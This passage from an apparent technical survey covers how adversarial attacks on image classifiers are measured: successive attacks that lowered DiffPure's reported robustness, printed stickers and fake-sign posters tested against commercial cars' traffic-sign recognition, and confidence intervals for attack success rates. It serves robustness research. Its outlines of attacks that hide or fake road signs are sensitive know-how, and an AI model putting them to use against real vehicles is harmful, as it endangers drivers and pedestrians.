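| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | All ten runs right | 17.19% |
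| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | Majority of ten runs | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Smooth changes under a different limit | Majority of 128 runs | 3.13% |

The classifier was WideResNet-70-16, a 70-layer network. Li and colleagues don't name it where they report 45.83%, but they use it in their main CIFAR-10 comparison. Their list of earlier results also includes 81.40% under BPDA, but that matches Nie and colleagues' figure for a smaller network, WideResNet-28-10, so it doesn't belong in this series. The first four teams used 512 test pictures each and Kassis and colleagues used 256, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

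**Better gradients and a different attack lowered the figure from 71% to 51%.** DiffPure removes noise in many small steps. Computing the gradient in the ordinary way requires storing the results of every step, which takes more memory than a graphics processor has. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process. It needs little memory, but numerical errors can build up. Lee and Kim avoided the adjoint method by attacking a shortened version of DiffPure that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so the ordinary calculation fits in memory. They then used the resulting pictures against the full defence.

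They also replaced AutoAttack with PGD, using 200 steps and 20 averaged draws. Results for the smaller network, WideResNet-28-10, separate the two changes:

| Gradients | AutoAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.64% | 74.38% |
| Shortened defence | 63.60% | 46.84% |

With the old gradients, PGD was slightly weaker than AutoAttack, so a tester who changed only the attack would have concluded that 70% accuracy was about right. Changing only the gradients would have lowered accuracy by seven points, while changing both lowered it by 24. With the new gradients, PGD was also stronger on the larger network, where it reduced accuracy to 51.13%, compared with 66.06% for AutoAttack. Part of that difference may be because AutoAttack stops at the first wrong label.

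In the original paper, Nie and colleagues also tested a version of DiffPure that adds noise at the start but removes it without further randomness. On the smaller network, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.86%, compared with 70.64% for the normal version. They took this as evidence that randomness makes the defence stronger. Li and colleagues later compared two similar versions under a better attack and got accuracies of 41.21% and 45.83%. The comparison is rough because the networks and noise-removal methods differed slightly, but it suggests that most of the 31-point gap arose because AutoAttack handles randomness poorly.

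The weak test also led to bad advice. Nie and colleagues reported that putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained network made it more robust. Lee and Kim found the opposite, with one such network keeping 69.03% accuracy on its own and 58.24% with DiffPure.

**Gradients through the whole defence.** Li and colleagues used the same number of steps and averaged draws as Lee and Kim, but computed the gradient through all of DiffPure, which lowered accuracy under attack from 51% to 46%. To save memory, they stored only some of the intermediate results and recalculated the others when needed. Doubling the averaged draws to 40 gave 45.64%, and doubling the steps to 400 gave 46.16%. Both changes were well within the variation between repeated tests, so this check gave no sign that more draws or steps would strengthen the attack.

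**A new search lowered the figure from 46% to 43%, and a new count lowered it to 23%.** Wang and colleagues argue that averaging gradients can weaken an attack. Suppose brightening part of a picture would fool the classifier on 60% of the noise draws, and darkening it would fool the classifier on the other 40%. The gradients of the two groups point in opposite directions, so their average may lead to a change that works on neither. DiffHammer estimates which draws share a weakness, gives their gradients more weight and largely ignores the rest. In the example, it would brighten that part of the picture and succeed 60% of the time.

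DiffHammer reduced average accuracy to 42.54%, against 52.73% for Wang and colleagues' own PGD test. But Li and colleagues had already reached 45.83% with a PGD attack that used more steps and twice as many draws, which reduces DiffHammer's advantage from ten points to about three. Its main advantage is speed, since it came close to its best result within 10 to 30 steps. It also carries one combined gradient back through the defence instead of ten separate ones. When Wang and colleagues propagated the ten gradients separately, accuracy fell by another 3.5 points, so 42.54% was not the lowest accuracy their method could produce.

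The drop from 42.54% to 22.66% comes from a stricter way of counting, not a stronger attack. Both figures come from the same experiment, but the lower one counts a picture as misclassified if any of ten runs gives a wrong label. Without any attack, DiffPure's accuracy is 90.98% on average and 76.56% on the stricter count, so the attack removed about 53% of the correct answers on the average count and about 70% on the stricter one.

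The 76.56% baseline may be too generous. DiffHammer's published procedure tests the picture with ten fresh draws at every step and reports the lowest score from any step, so an attacked picture could have many more chances to fail than a clean one. Choosing the worst of many tests favours the attacker even when every draw is new. Wang and colleagues say that testing inside the search leaks no information because the draws are new, which is true of each test taken alone but not of the lowest score chosen from all of them.

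**Repaired gradients (23% to 17%).** Kassis and colleagues found errors in earlier programs for computing gradients through diffusion purification. For example, a program that recalculates an intermediate result has to use exactly the same time value as before, but a widely used software library rounds these values in a way that can make them differ. Kassis and colleagues also say that DiffHammer's code actually uses a version of Lee and Kim's shortened process, and implements it incorrectly.

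Their best evidence is a rerun of DiffHammer with their own gradients, which lowered accuracy by the stricter count from 22.66% to 10.16%. The same change lowered accuracy under DiffAttack, another published attack, from 33.79% to 15.63%. Because the method and the count stayed the same in both cases, these drops support the complaint about gradients. They also show that Li and colleagues' level curve, or any similar check, can't rule out a mistake in the program.

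Kassis and colleagues also reject the idea behind DiffHammer. They argue that an attack with correct gradients changes how the purifier behaves, so the noise draws don't fall into fixed groups of vulnerable and safe ones, and favouring one group only hinders the attack. Their results support this less clearly. Against DiffPure, the repaired DiffHammer did better than the standard attack by the stricter count, leaving accuracy at 10.16% instead of 17.19%. They call such differences random variation, but this one amounts to 18 of 256 pictures. Under majority vote, the two attacks differed by only three pictures. Against GDMP, a related defence, DiffHammer did clearly worse, leaving majority-vote accuracy at 25.39% compared with 16.80% for the standard attack.

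The clean accuracy reported with the 17.19% is 89.06%, far above the 76.56% that Wang and colleagues measured over ten tries. Kassis and colleagues probably ran each clean picture only once. If so, 89.06% is the wrong baseline for a count that allows ten tries at every step of the search.

Adding a majority vote to DiffPure raised its accuracy under attack from 17% to 39.45%. The original DiffPure doesn't vote, so the higher figure applies only to an operator who adds the vote. That operator's clean accuracy is 91.02%, which makes the ASR about 57%.

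**From 39% to 3%: another kind of change.** An ordinary gradient attack alters each pixel separately, which leaves a fine grain that DiffPure's noise can cover up. Kassis and colleagues built an attack that makes smoother changes across neighbouring pixels:

1. Add a change to the picture, as in an ordinary attack.
2. Pass the result through a series of filters that replace each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. Every pixel has its own set of weights.
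3. Adjust the change and the weights together to make the purified picture fool the classifier.
4. Add a penalty whenever the altered picture looks too different from the original, and discard any final picture that is over the limit.

They measured the difference with LPIPS, which compares the features a trained neural network finds in two pictures and roughly approximates human judgement. They set the limit at 0.05 because earlier research found that changes below it were hard to notice. This limit replaced the 8/255 budget, so individual pixels could change much more. DiffPure still classified only 8 of the 256 pictures correctly (3.13%), even with a vote of 128 runs, which should have made the attack harder than the earlier vote of ten did.

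The 3.13% doesn't refute any claim about DiffPure at 8/255. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the threat model the defence's developers stated, although results outside it can still be important. But Nie and colleagues also presented DiffPure as protection against kinds of attack they hadn't anticipated, and the smooth attack is a fair test of that claim.

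## Measuring printed and photographed attacks

A printed pattern that fools a classifier in one photograph may fail in the next, because no two photographs have exactly the same pixels. The success rate of a sticker on a road sign therefore depends on whether the tester counts photographs, drives past the sign or prints.

### Why one print gives different results

Printing alone changes the pattern. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), 99.34% of the pixels differed between three digital patches and their printed copies. That figure includes tiny differences, so it doesn't show how far the colours shifted. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured colour shift by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. The printed colours were on average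 about 46% less vivid than the requested ones.

Colour errors weaken some patterns much more than others. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) simulated colour errors of up to 20%. The success rate of an ordinary patch fell from 89.4% to 83.3%, but that of a patch limited to a narrow range of brightness fell from 74.2% to 27.3%.

Distance removes fine detail from an attack pattern, and motion blur and poor focus have a similar effect. Shrestha and colleagues designed a decal for vehicle roofs, two metres wide and 256 dots across, to fool a drone's camera. At a height where one camera pixel covers 5.6 cm, each pixel averages a block about seven dots wide and seven dots high, so any finer pattern disappears. In their simulations, the attack succeeded on 69.1% of vehicles seen from 19 to 30 metres and 3.6% of those seen from 50 to 63 metres.

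Angle and lighting also affect whether a printed attack works. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested a printed patch against a detector, a program that finds and labels the objects in a picture. The patch still worked when they turned it by up to 40° around two axes, but failed beyond 20° around the third. With the camera's exposure fixed, the printed patch also stopped working once bright light overexposed the picture, while the same patch pasted in digitally worked at every brightness.

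Simulated light can make an attack look stronger than it is. With the printed patch in view under a coloured lamp, the detector scored 0.40 on a common accuracy measure. When Schack and colleagues imitated the lamp digitally as closely as they could, the detector scored only 0.14.

### Designing a pattern for many views

The usual remedy is the averaging method from the previous section, Expectation over Transformation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed it for this problem. The attacker simulates many views of the object and searches for one pattern that works across them:

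$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^*\mid t(x'))-\lambda\,d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

Here *T* is the range of simulated views, *t* is one view drawn from it, *y\** is the label the attacker wants, *d* measures how different the altered object looks in that view, and λ sets how much that difference counts. For 3D-printed objects, *T* included every rotation, light from half to twice the normal level, and colour errors of up to 30%. A wider range of views usually requires a more visible change to the object.

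Athalye and colleagues counted the share of views in which the classifier gave the target label. Over 200 simulated objects the average was 83.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points, so some patterns did far worse than others. They then printed two objects and took 100 photographs of each:

| Object and target | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, to be labelled "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
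| Baseball, to be labelled "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The attack on the turtle succeeds in 82% of photographs if only "rifle" counts as success, and in 98% if any wrong label counts. Both figures come from one turtle, photographed by people who walked around it and chose the angles. Another 100 photographs would give a better estimate for that turtle, but would not show how often the method works on other objects.

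*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) reports that most white-box physical attacks now combine this averaging with a penalty for colours that printers can't reproduce.

### The stop-sign stickers

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) attacked a real stop sign with black and white stickers that looked like graffiti. They kept the stickers on the sign because they couldn't alter the background, and made them visible because a camera might not record a very faint change. They designed the stickers using real photographs of signs as well as simulated changes.

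They first photographed the sign from 15 fixed positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60°. A photograph counted as a success if the classifier gave the target label, "Speed Limit 45", and had labelled a clean sign correctly from the same position. One sticker design succeeded from all 15 positions and another from 10. Some successes were narrow. From 5 feet at 45°, the classifier gave the first design a score of 0.37 for "Speed Limit 45" and 0.31 for "Stop".

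They then filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The first design succeeded on 84.8% of these frames. A similar design for a second classifier succeeded in 12 of the 15 positions and on 87.5% of the frames.

The researchers had cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled it. With roughly random crops, the targeted success rate fell to 70% for the first classifier and 60% for the second. A real car has to find the sign before it can label it, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection. Eykholt and colleagues later extended their method to a detector.

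They expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames, so they treated a high success rate per frame as a sign that the attack would work on the road. Later tests showed that a high rate per frame doesn't guarantee this.

### Why fooling most frames may not fool the car

For *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues filmed printed stop signs from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They measured how often four detectors missed the signs at each distance and used these rates in a driving simulator. The attacks succeeded in up to 71.2% of frames, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign in ten drives at each of three speeds.

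One reason is that the attacks often failed while the car still had time to brake. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. An attack called SIB had an average success rate of 53.1%, but the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames taken 15 to 20 metres from it.

The 71.2% is also misleading in itself because it averages nine distance ranges, and in the five beyond 20 metres that detector never found a clean sign either. By the same calculation, a clean sign would have an "attack success rate" of 66.4%, so the attack added only about five percentage points. Eykholt and his co-authors avoided this error by counting only positions from which the classifier labelled the clean sign correctly.

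### Tests on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four 2023 or 2024 car models on sale in the United States. They chose three published attacks that hide signs: RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues' method), SIB and FTE. They built each attack on two substitute networks because they had no access to the cars' software. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, giving five functions to test and 30 combinations of function, attack and substitute network.

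The researchers drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign.

| Function | Clean sign displayed | Attack patterns that worked | Car remembered a sign after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
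| Car 1, stop sign | 3 of 3 drives | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 3 of 3 drives | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 3 of 3 drives | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 3 of 3 drives | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 3 of 3 drives | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% against networks the attacker hadn't used to build the pattern. The two patterns that worked, one from RP2 and one from SIB, hid the stop sign from car 2 in all three drives. FTE had the highest published rate, 89.8%, but worked on none of the cars.

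The fall from 51.6% to 6.67% shows that the published rates were a poor guide to these cars. It doesn't measure how much safer the cars are than research networks, because the first figure is mostly a share of frames and the second is a share of combinations. The 6.67% figure also doesn't describe the risk to any particular driver. A driver of car 2 who meets one of the two effective patterns would probably miss the warning every time, while drivers of the other cars may be safe from all six patterns.

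Three drives per combination also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. An attack that works on 30% of drives would fail three times in a row about a third of the time. Wang, Xie and colleagues argue that a few more drives would probably change nothing because the three results always agreed, but that agreement is weak evidence for any single combination. Their practical reason is better. Thirty drives per sign would take at least ten hours per car, and the light would change during the test.

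### How a car's memory changes the result

To find out why the attacks failed, the researchers showed each parked car a clean sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

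If a car stores a sign after detecting it once, a hiding attack must work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. An appearing attack, which makes the car recognise a sign that isn't there, needs to work only once.

Suppose an attack always fails in the first half of a car's approach and always works in the second half, so its average success rate per frame is 50%. An attack meant to hide a real sign would never succeed under these conditions, because the car would already have stored the sign, while an attack meant to make a false sign appear would always succeed.

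Wang, Xie and colleagues turned this into two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks:

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}f_i^{\,d/(nvt)},\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

The approach has length *d* and is divided into *n* equal stretches, and *f<sub>i</sub>* is the attack's success rate per frame in stretch *i*. The car travels at speed *v* and takes time *t* to store a sign, so it has *d*/(*vt*) chances to do so. SysAA is the at-least-once rate from the section on repetition, with a different success probability in each stretch.

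The new measures lowered most of the hiding rates sharply:

| Hiding attack on a stop sign | Average per frame | SysHA |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, white-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, white-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, white-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| Average of the three on six other networks | 39.1% | 12.6% |

SysHA and SysAA also reversed the ranking of two SIB attacks. Counted per frame, SIB's white-box hiding attack was about three times as successful as its appearing attack. But the appearing attack has a SysAA of 87.6%, nearly twice the hiding attack's SysHA. Nesting a small fake sign inside a large one also made little difference to SysAA. It raised an appearing attack's average success rate per frame by 22 points, but its SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

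These figures are calculated from filmed signs and depend heavily on *t*, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. For example, a hiding attack might work 80% of the time in every stretch of a 30-metre approach at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to store a sign, it has about 2.2 chances to do so, and SysHA is 61%. If it needs 0.05 seconds, it has about 45 chances, and SysHA is practically zero. The researchers averaged over values of *t* between these two, so their percentages are better for comparing attacks than for predicting what one car will do.

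Memory alone can't explain the failed attacks either. Car 1 resisted all six patterns even though it showed no such memory, and the only car that any pattern fooled was car 2, which had it. The attacks may have transferred badly from the substitute networks to the cars' own software.

### Twenty frames

The effect is easiest to see with a car that takes 20 frames of a sign and stores it after a single detection. A hiding attack that works on 90% of frames must work on all 20. If the frames are independent, the chance is

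$$0.9^{20}\approx 12\%$$

An appearing attack that works on only 10% of frames fails overall only if it fails on all 20, so it succeeds with probability

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%$$

The attack with the much lower rate per frame is therefore far more likely to succeed. If the car took a majority vote instead, the hiding attack would succeed more than 99.99% of the time and the appearing attack almost never. A tester can't predict the outcome from a rate per frame without knowing how the car combines frames.

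Neighbouring frames aren't independent, though. A camera taking 20 frames a second in a car at 30 mph moves only about 67 cm between frames. The distance, angle, light and exposure hardly change, so a detector that misses the sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Twenty frames therefore give the detector fewer than 20 independent chances to detect the sign.

Suppose the frames come in four blocks of five, and all five frames in a block give the same result. The hiding attack now has to succeed only four times, so its chance of success rises to 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 66%. If all 20 frames always give the same result, because the result depends only on the light that day, the chance is 90%.

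Success can also depend on distance in a way that prevents the attack from ever hiding the sign for a whole drive. If the attack always fails in the two frames closest to the sign and always works in the other 18, its success rate per frame is still 90%, but the car detects the sign on every drive.

| How results vary between frames | Hiding, works on 90% of frames | Appearing, works on 10% of frames |
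|---|---|---|
| Independently | 12% | 88% |
| In four blocks of five | 66% | 34% |
| All 20 agree on each drive | 90% | 10% |
| The same two frames always differ from the rest | 0% | 100% |

Every row has the same per-frame rates, so a tester who keeps only the average can't tell which row applies, however much video they collect. The tester has to record the frames in which the attack succeeded on each drive, or count each drive as one success or failure. The simulation by Wang, Luo and colleagues dropped detections independently within each distance range, which would tend to understate the success of a hiding attack whose failures come in clusters.

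### Newer tests and the events they count

Recent results support the idea that making a detector see a fake sign is easier than hiding a real one. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design posters that detectors mistake for signs. The posters worked on 83.3% of frames overall, but the fake stop sign worked on only 47.8% of frames at night. On two commercial systems, the posters succeeded in 97% of drives, with ten drives per scenario. After each drive, the researchers moved the car away and cleared its memory so that one success could not carry over into the next drive.

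They also showed 121 people the images, and 21% thought the fake stop sign was real. A tester needs this check because a poster that most people take for a stop sign isn't an adversarial example.

An appearing attack still has to work early enough to affect the car's driving. In ten simulated drives, the new posters made the car stop every time, while SIB's fake stop sign never did, because the detector recognised it only at short range. Wang, Xie and colleagues had reported a SysAA of 87.6% for SIB's appearing attack. The two results come from different set-ups and needn't conflict, since a fake stop sign can appear on the dashboard too late to make the car stop.

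*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, 2026) also found, in a simulator, that an attack's effect needs to last. One pedestrian wearing a printed pattern never stopped the car in ten drives. Two pedestrians moving together stopped it in up to half of the drives, but two standing still never did.

*RACF* (2026), a paper on making self-driving cars more resilient, counts a defence as successful only if the car brakes for the stop sign and stops within a set safe distance, so late braking is a failure. Success rates per frame and per event can also change by similar amounts. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), using a patch on a model it wasn't designed for lowered the per-frame success rate by 15.8 points and the rate per driving scenario by 14.6 points.

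Many physical tests are still very small. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that a defence raised accuracy on a stickered sign from 37.5% to 75%. Those percentages are 6 and 12 correct answers out of 16, from four networks each run on photographs taken at four distances. The results are useful as a demonstration, but using another print or taking the photographs at another time could change them considerably.

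Shrestha and colleagues were more cautious about their printed decals. They photographed model cars with and without a decal, and the attack failed in all 21 pairs that matched the heights in their simulation. They calculated that the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, so the photographs don't rule out the 12.1% rate from the simulation. The calculation assumes that the 21 pairs are independent, but they came from only seven camera positions. Counting each position once would raise the upper limit to about 35%.

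### A test plan for a printed attack

The following plan is for a stop sign, but most of it applies to any printed pattern.

1. **Define the event.** Before testing, decide what counts as a success, such as the car failing to display the sign, or failing to brake, by a fixed distance from the line. For an appearing attack, the event might be an unnecessary stop.
2. **Make several prints.** Print each pattern at least three times, if possible on different printers, and give each print its own number. Athalye and colleagues found that colours varied between prints from the same process.
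3. **Add two comparisons.** Test a clean sign and a sign with an ordinary patch of the same size. In the simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, one detector lost 5.3% of vehicles under the optimised decal and 4.9% under a plain design, so nearly all of the apparent success came from covering part of the vehicle.
4. **Photograph fixed viewpoints.** Use a grid of distances and angles that reaches as far as the system can recognise a clean sign. Report each position separately, and leave out positions where the system misses the clean sign. This shows where the attack is weak.
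5. **Drive the whole approach.** Start beyond the distance at which the system recognises a clean sign, use normal speeds on a closed track, and repeat the drives in bright, dull and night-time light. Alternate the attacked, clean and plain-patch signs so that changing light affects all three. Clear the system's memory before every drive.
6. **Count drives and keep the frames.** Give the number of successful drives for each print and lighting condition. Save the result for every frame, with its distance and time, to show when the attack failed.

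With three prints, three lighting conditions and ten drives for each pairing, the attacked sign needs 90 drives. These aren't 90 independent results, because drives with the same print share its flaws. The next section covers the resulting uncertainty. Separate counts for each print are also needed to estimate how often an attacker could succeed. If the attack succeeds on 45 of the 90 drives, all three prints may work about half the time, or one may work on all 30 of its drives and the other two on only 15 of their combined 60. In the second case, an attacker could test several prints in private and put up only the best one, so the 50% average would be far below the attacker's actual success rate.

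## Working out how uncertain the rate is

Suppose a classifier labels 256 test images correctly and an attack then succeeds on 51 of them, for an ASR of 19.9%. Another 256 such images from the same source would probably give a slightly different rate. A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the rate over all such images. If many testers drew their own samples and each calculated a 95% interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

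### An interval for independent images

If the tester picks the images at random and each one counts as a single success or failure, the standard error of a measured rate *p̂* over *n* images is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

At 20% success on 256 images, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 points, so the true rate probably lies between 15% and 25%. For an attack success rate (ASR), the image count includes only images the model classified correctly before the attack. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

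The simple interval works badly when successes are rare. With 2 successes in 100, it runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, although a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this by working out the standard error for each possible true rate, and keeping the rates that lie within 1.96 of their own standard errors from the measured one. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

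The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. For *s* successes, the lower limit is the rate at which *s* or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which *s* or fewer would. Statistics programs compute the limits as quantiles of a Beta distribution:

$$\text{lower}=B_{0.025}(s,\;n-s+1),\qquad \text{upper}=B_{0.975}(s+1,\;n-s)$$

| Successes | Simple interval | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
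|---|---|---|---|
| 51 of 256 | 15.0% to 24.8% | 15.5% to 25.2% | 15.2% to 25.3% |
| 2 of 100 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |

The Wilson interval is a good default. The Clopper-Pearson interval is usually a little wider, but it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, so it suits a tester who must not overstate what the data show.

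### When the attack never succeeds

After *n* failures in a row, the tester mainly wants an upper limit. With 95% confidence, that limit is the rate *u* at which *n* straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-u)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad u=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

So after zero successes in 100 independent trials, the true rate could still be about 3%. The limits in the table are slightly higher because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side. The 13.3% limit for the printed roof decals in the previous section comes from this formula with *n* = 21. Ruling out a rate as low as the OpenSSH attack's one success in 10,000 tries would take about 30,000 failures in a row.

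### Repeated tries on the same image

Suppose a tester submits 100 altered images 50 times each to a randomised defence and finds a single-try rate of 20%. If the 5,000 results were independent, the margin would be only 1.1 points. They aren't, because an image that fooled the defence once is more likely than others to fool it again. The usual correction is the design effect:

$$D=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{D}$$

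Here *m* is the number of tries per image and ρ is the correlation between two tries on the same image. With ρ = 0.5, *D* is 25.5, so the 5,000 results give about as much information as 196 independent ones, and the margin is 5.6 points.

The correlation depends on how much the per-image success probabilities differ:

$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

ρ is 0 if every image has the same probability of success, and 1 if each image either always works or never does. For the three example systems in the section on repetition, all with a single-try rate of 10%, ρ is 0, 0.11 and 1. The same 5,000 submissions would give as much information as 5,000, about 780 and 100 independent results, respectively.

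A tester who wants a precise single-try rate should therefore spend the effort on more images. With ρ = 0.5, 5,000 submissions could be divided in these ways:

| Images | Tries per image | Equivalent independent results |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 196 |
| 500 | 10 | 909 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 3,333 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |

With only 100 images, the equivalent number never exceeds 200, however often the tester resubmits them. The at-least-once rate is different because, as shown earlier, an unbiased estimate for ten tries requires at least ten trials per image.

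Tests of language models have the same problem when several questions share one text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that accounting for such groups can more than triple the standard error. If the standard error triples, the design effect is nine, so 900 questions give only as much precision as 100 independent ones.

If every image has the same number of tries, the tester doesn't need to estimate ρ. They can average the results for each image and treat those averages as the data. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the averages divided by √*n*.

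The same method can be applied to the earlier example of 45 successes in 90 drives. Suppose the three printed signs, with 30 drives each, had 30, 7 and 8 successes. Treating the drives as independent gives 50%, plus or minus 10 points. But the averages for the three prints are 100%, 23% and 27%, which gives a standard error of 25 points. With only three values, the multiplier for a 95% margin is 4.3 instead of 1.96, so the margin is more than 100 points. The test therefore gives almost no information about how well a fourth print would work.

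### Resampling whole images

For quantities without a convenient formula, such as the at-least-once rate, a tester can use the bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples by resampling the existing one:

1. Keep all the results for each image together.
2. Draw 100 images at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and take all 50 results for each one drawn.
3. Calculate the rate from this new set.
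4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the rates and use the values 2.5% from each end as the limits.

Resampling the 5,000 individual results instead would break up the groups and give an interval that is much too narrow. If several test photographs show the same object, the tester should resample objects rather than photographs. The bootstrap fails when the attack never succeeds, because every resampled set has a success rate of zero. It is also unreliable with very few groups, as in the example with three prints.

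### Comparing two defences on the same images

Nie and colleagues checked whether their sample of 512 CIFAR-10 images was representative. They tested eleven adversarially trained networks on it and compared the results with published ones for the whole test set. Ten of the eleven had higher robust accuracy on the sample, by up to three percentage points, so the sample was probably slightly easier than the full set. They write that the methods kept the same order, but two networks that were less than a point apart on the full set swapped places.

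Luck of this kind affects all the networks in a similar way, so much of it cancels out when two defences are tested on the same images and the tester looks at the difference. Suppose an attack on 256 images, which both defences label correctly beforehand, gives these results:

| | Attack succeeds against B | Attack fails against B |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack succeeds against A** | 45 | 6 |
| **Attack fails against A** | 20 | 185 |

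The ASR is 19.9% for A and 25.4% for B, a difference of 5.5 points. If the tester treats the two results as separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.8 to 12.7 points, so the defences could be equally good.

A paired comparison gives each image a difference *d<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 if the attack succeeds only against B, −1 if it succeeds only against A, and 0 otherwise. The standard error, in the form given by *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), is

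$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

This comes to 2.0 points, and the interval for the difference is 1.6 to 9.3 points, so A is probably better against this attack. McNemar's test, which uses only the 26 images on which the defences differ, supports the same conclusion. If the defences were equally good, each of those images would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would happen about 0.9% of the time.

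With randomised defences, the tester should average several runs for each image before taking the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variation due to the choice of questions from the variation in a model's answers. On a programming test with 164 questions, averaging repeated runs reduces the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 points to 1 or 2.

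### Other images, other seeds and other networks

An interval covers only what the tester varied. Nie and colleagues give DiffPure's robust accuracy with the smaller of their two networks as 70.64% ± 0.39. The choice of 512 images alone creates a 95% margin of about 4 points, so the ±0.39 can't include it, and probably describes repeated runs on the same images. A report should say which of these questions its interval answers:

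| Question | What the tester has to vary |
|---|---|
| Would other images give the same rate? | The sample of images, or a bootstrap of it |
| Would the same attack do as well with other random numbers? | The attack seed, with the same images and network |
| Would another network trained in the same way do as well? | The training seed, with a new attack on each network |
| Would another attacker do better? | No resampling can answer this |

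**Attack seeds.** In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated an attack with three seeds on eleven ImageNet classifiers, using the same 1,000 images each time. The attack redraws each image with a generative model, guided by the classifier's scores. Across the seeds, accuracy under attack had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points for any one classifier and at most 0.3 for the average of all eleven. The average varied less because differences between seeds partly cancelled out across classifiers.

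At an accuracy of 20%, choosing 1,000 images at random gives a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the choice of images mattered at least as much as the seed for most of these classifiers. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation between seeds, and the true value could easily be half as large or several times larger. Results could also vary more for an attack with a less reliable search.

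Retraining can change the result far more. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. They stopped training each network once it labelled 99.4% of the test images correctly. Then they ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change to an image within a budget can alter its label.

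| Budget per pixel (share of the input scale) | Average share of images proved robust | Standard deviation across the ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The best and worst networks were up to 83 points apart in provable robustness. These differences couldn't be seen from ordinary accuracy, which had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points across the networks. When Le and Cao divided the test images into two halves, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other (the correlation was at least 0.966), so the differences weren't due to a few images that happened to favor some networks.

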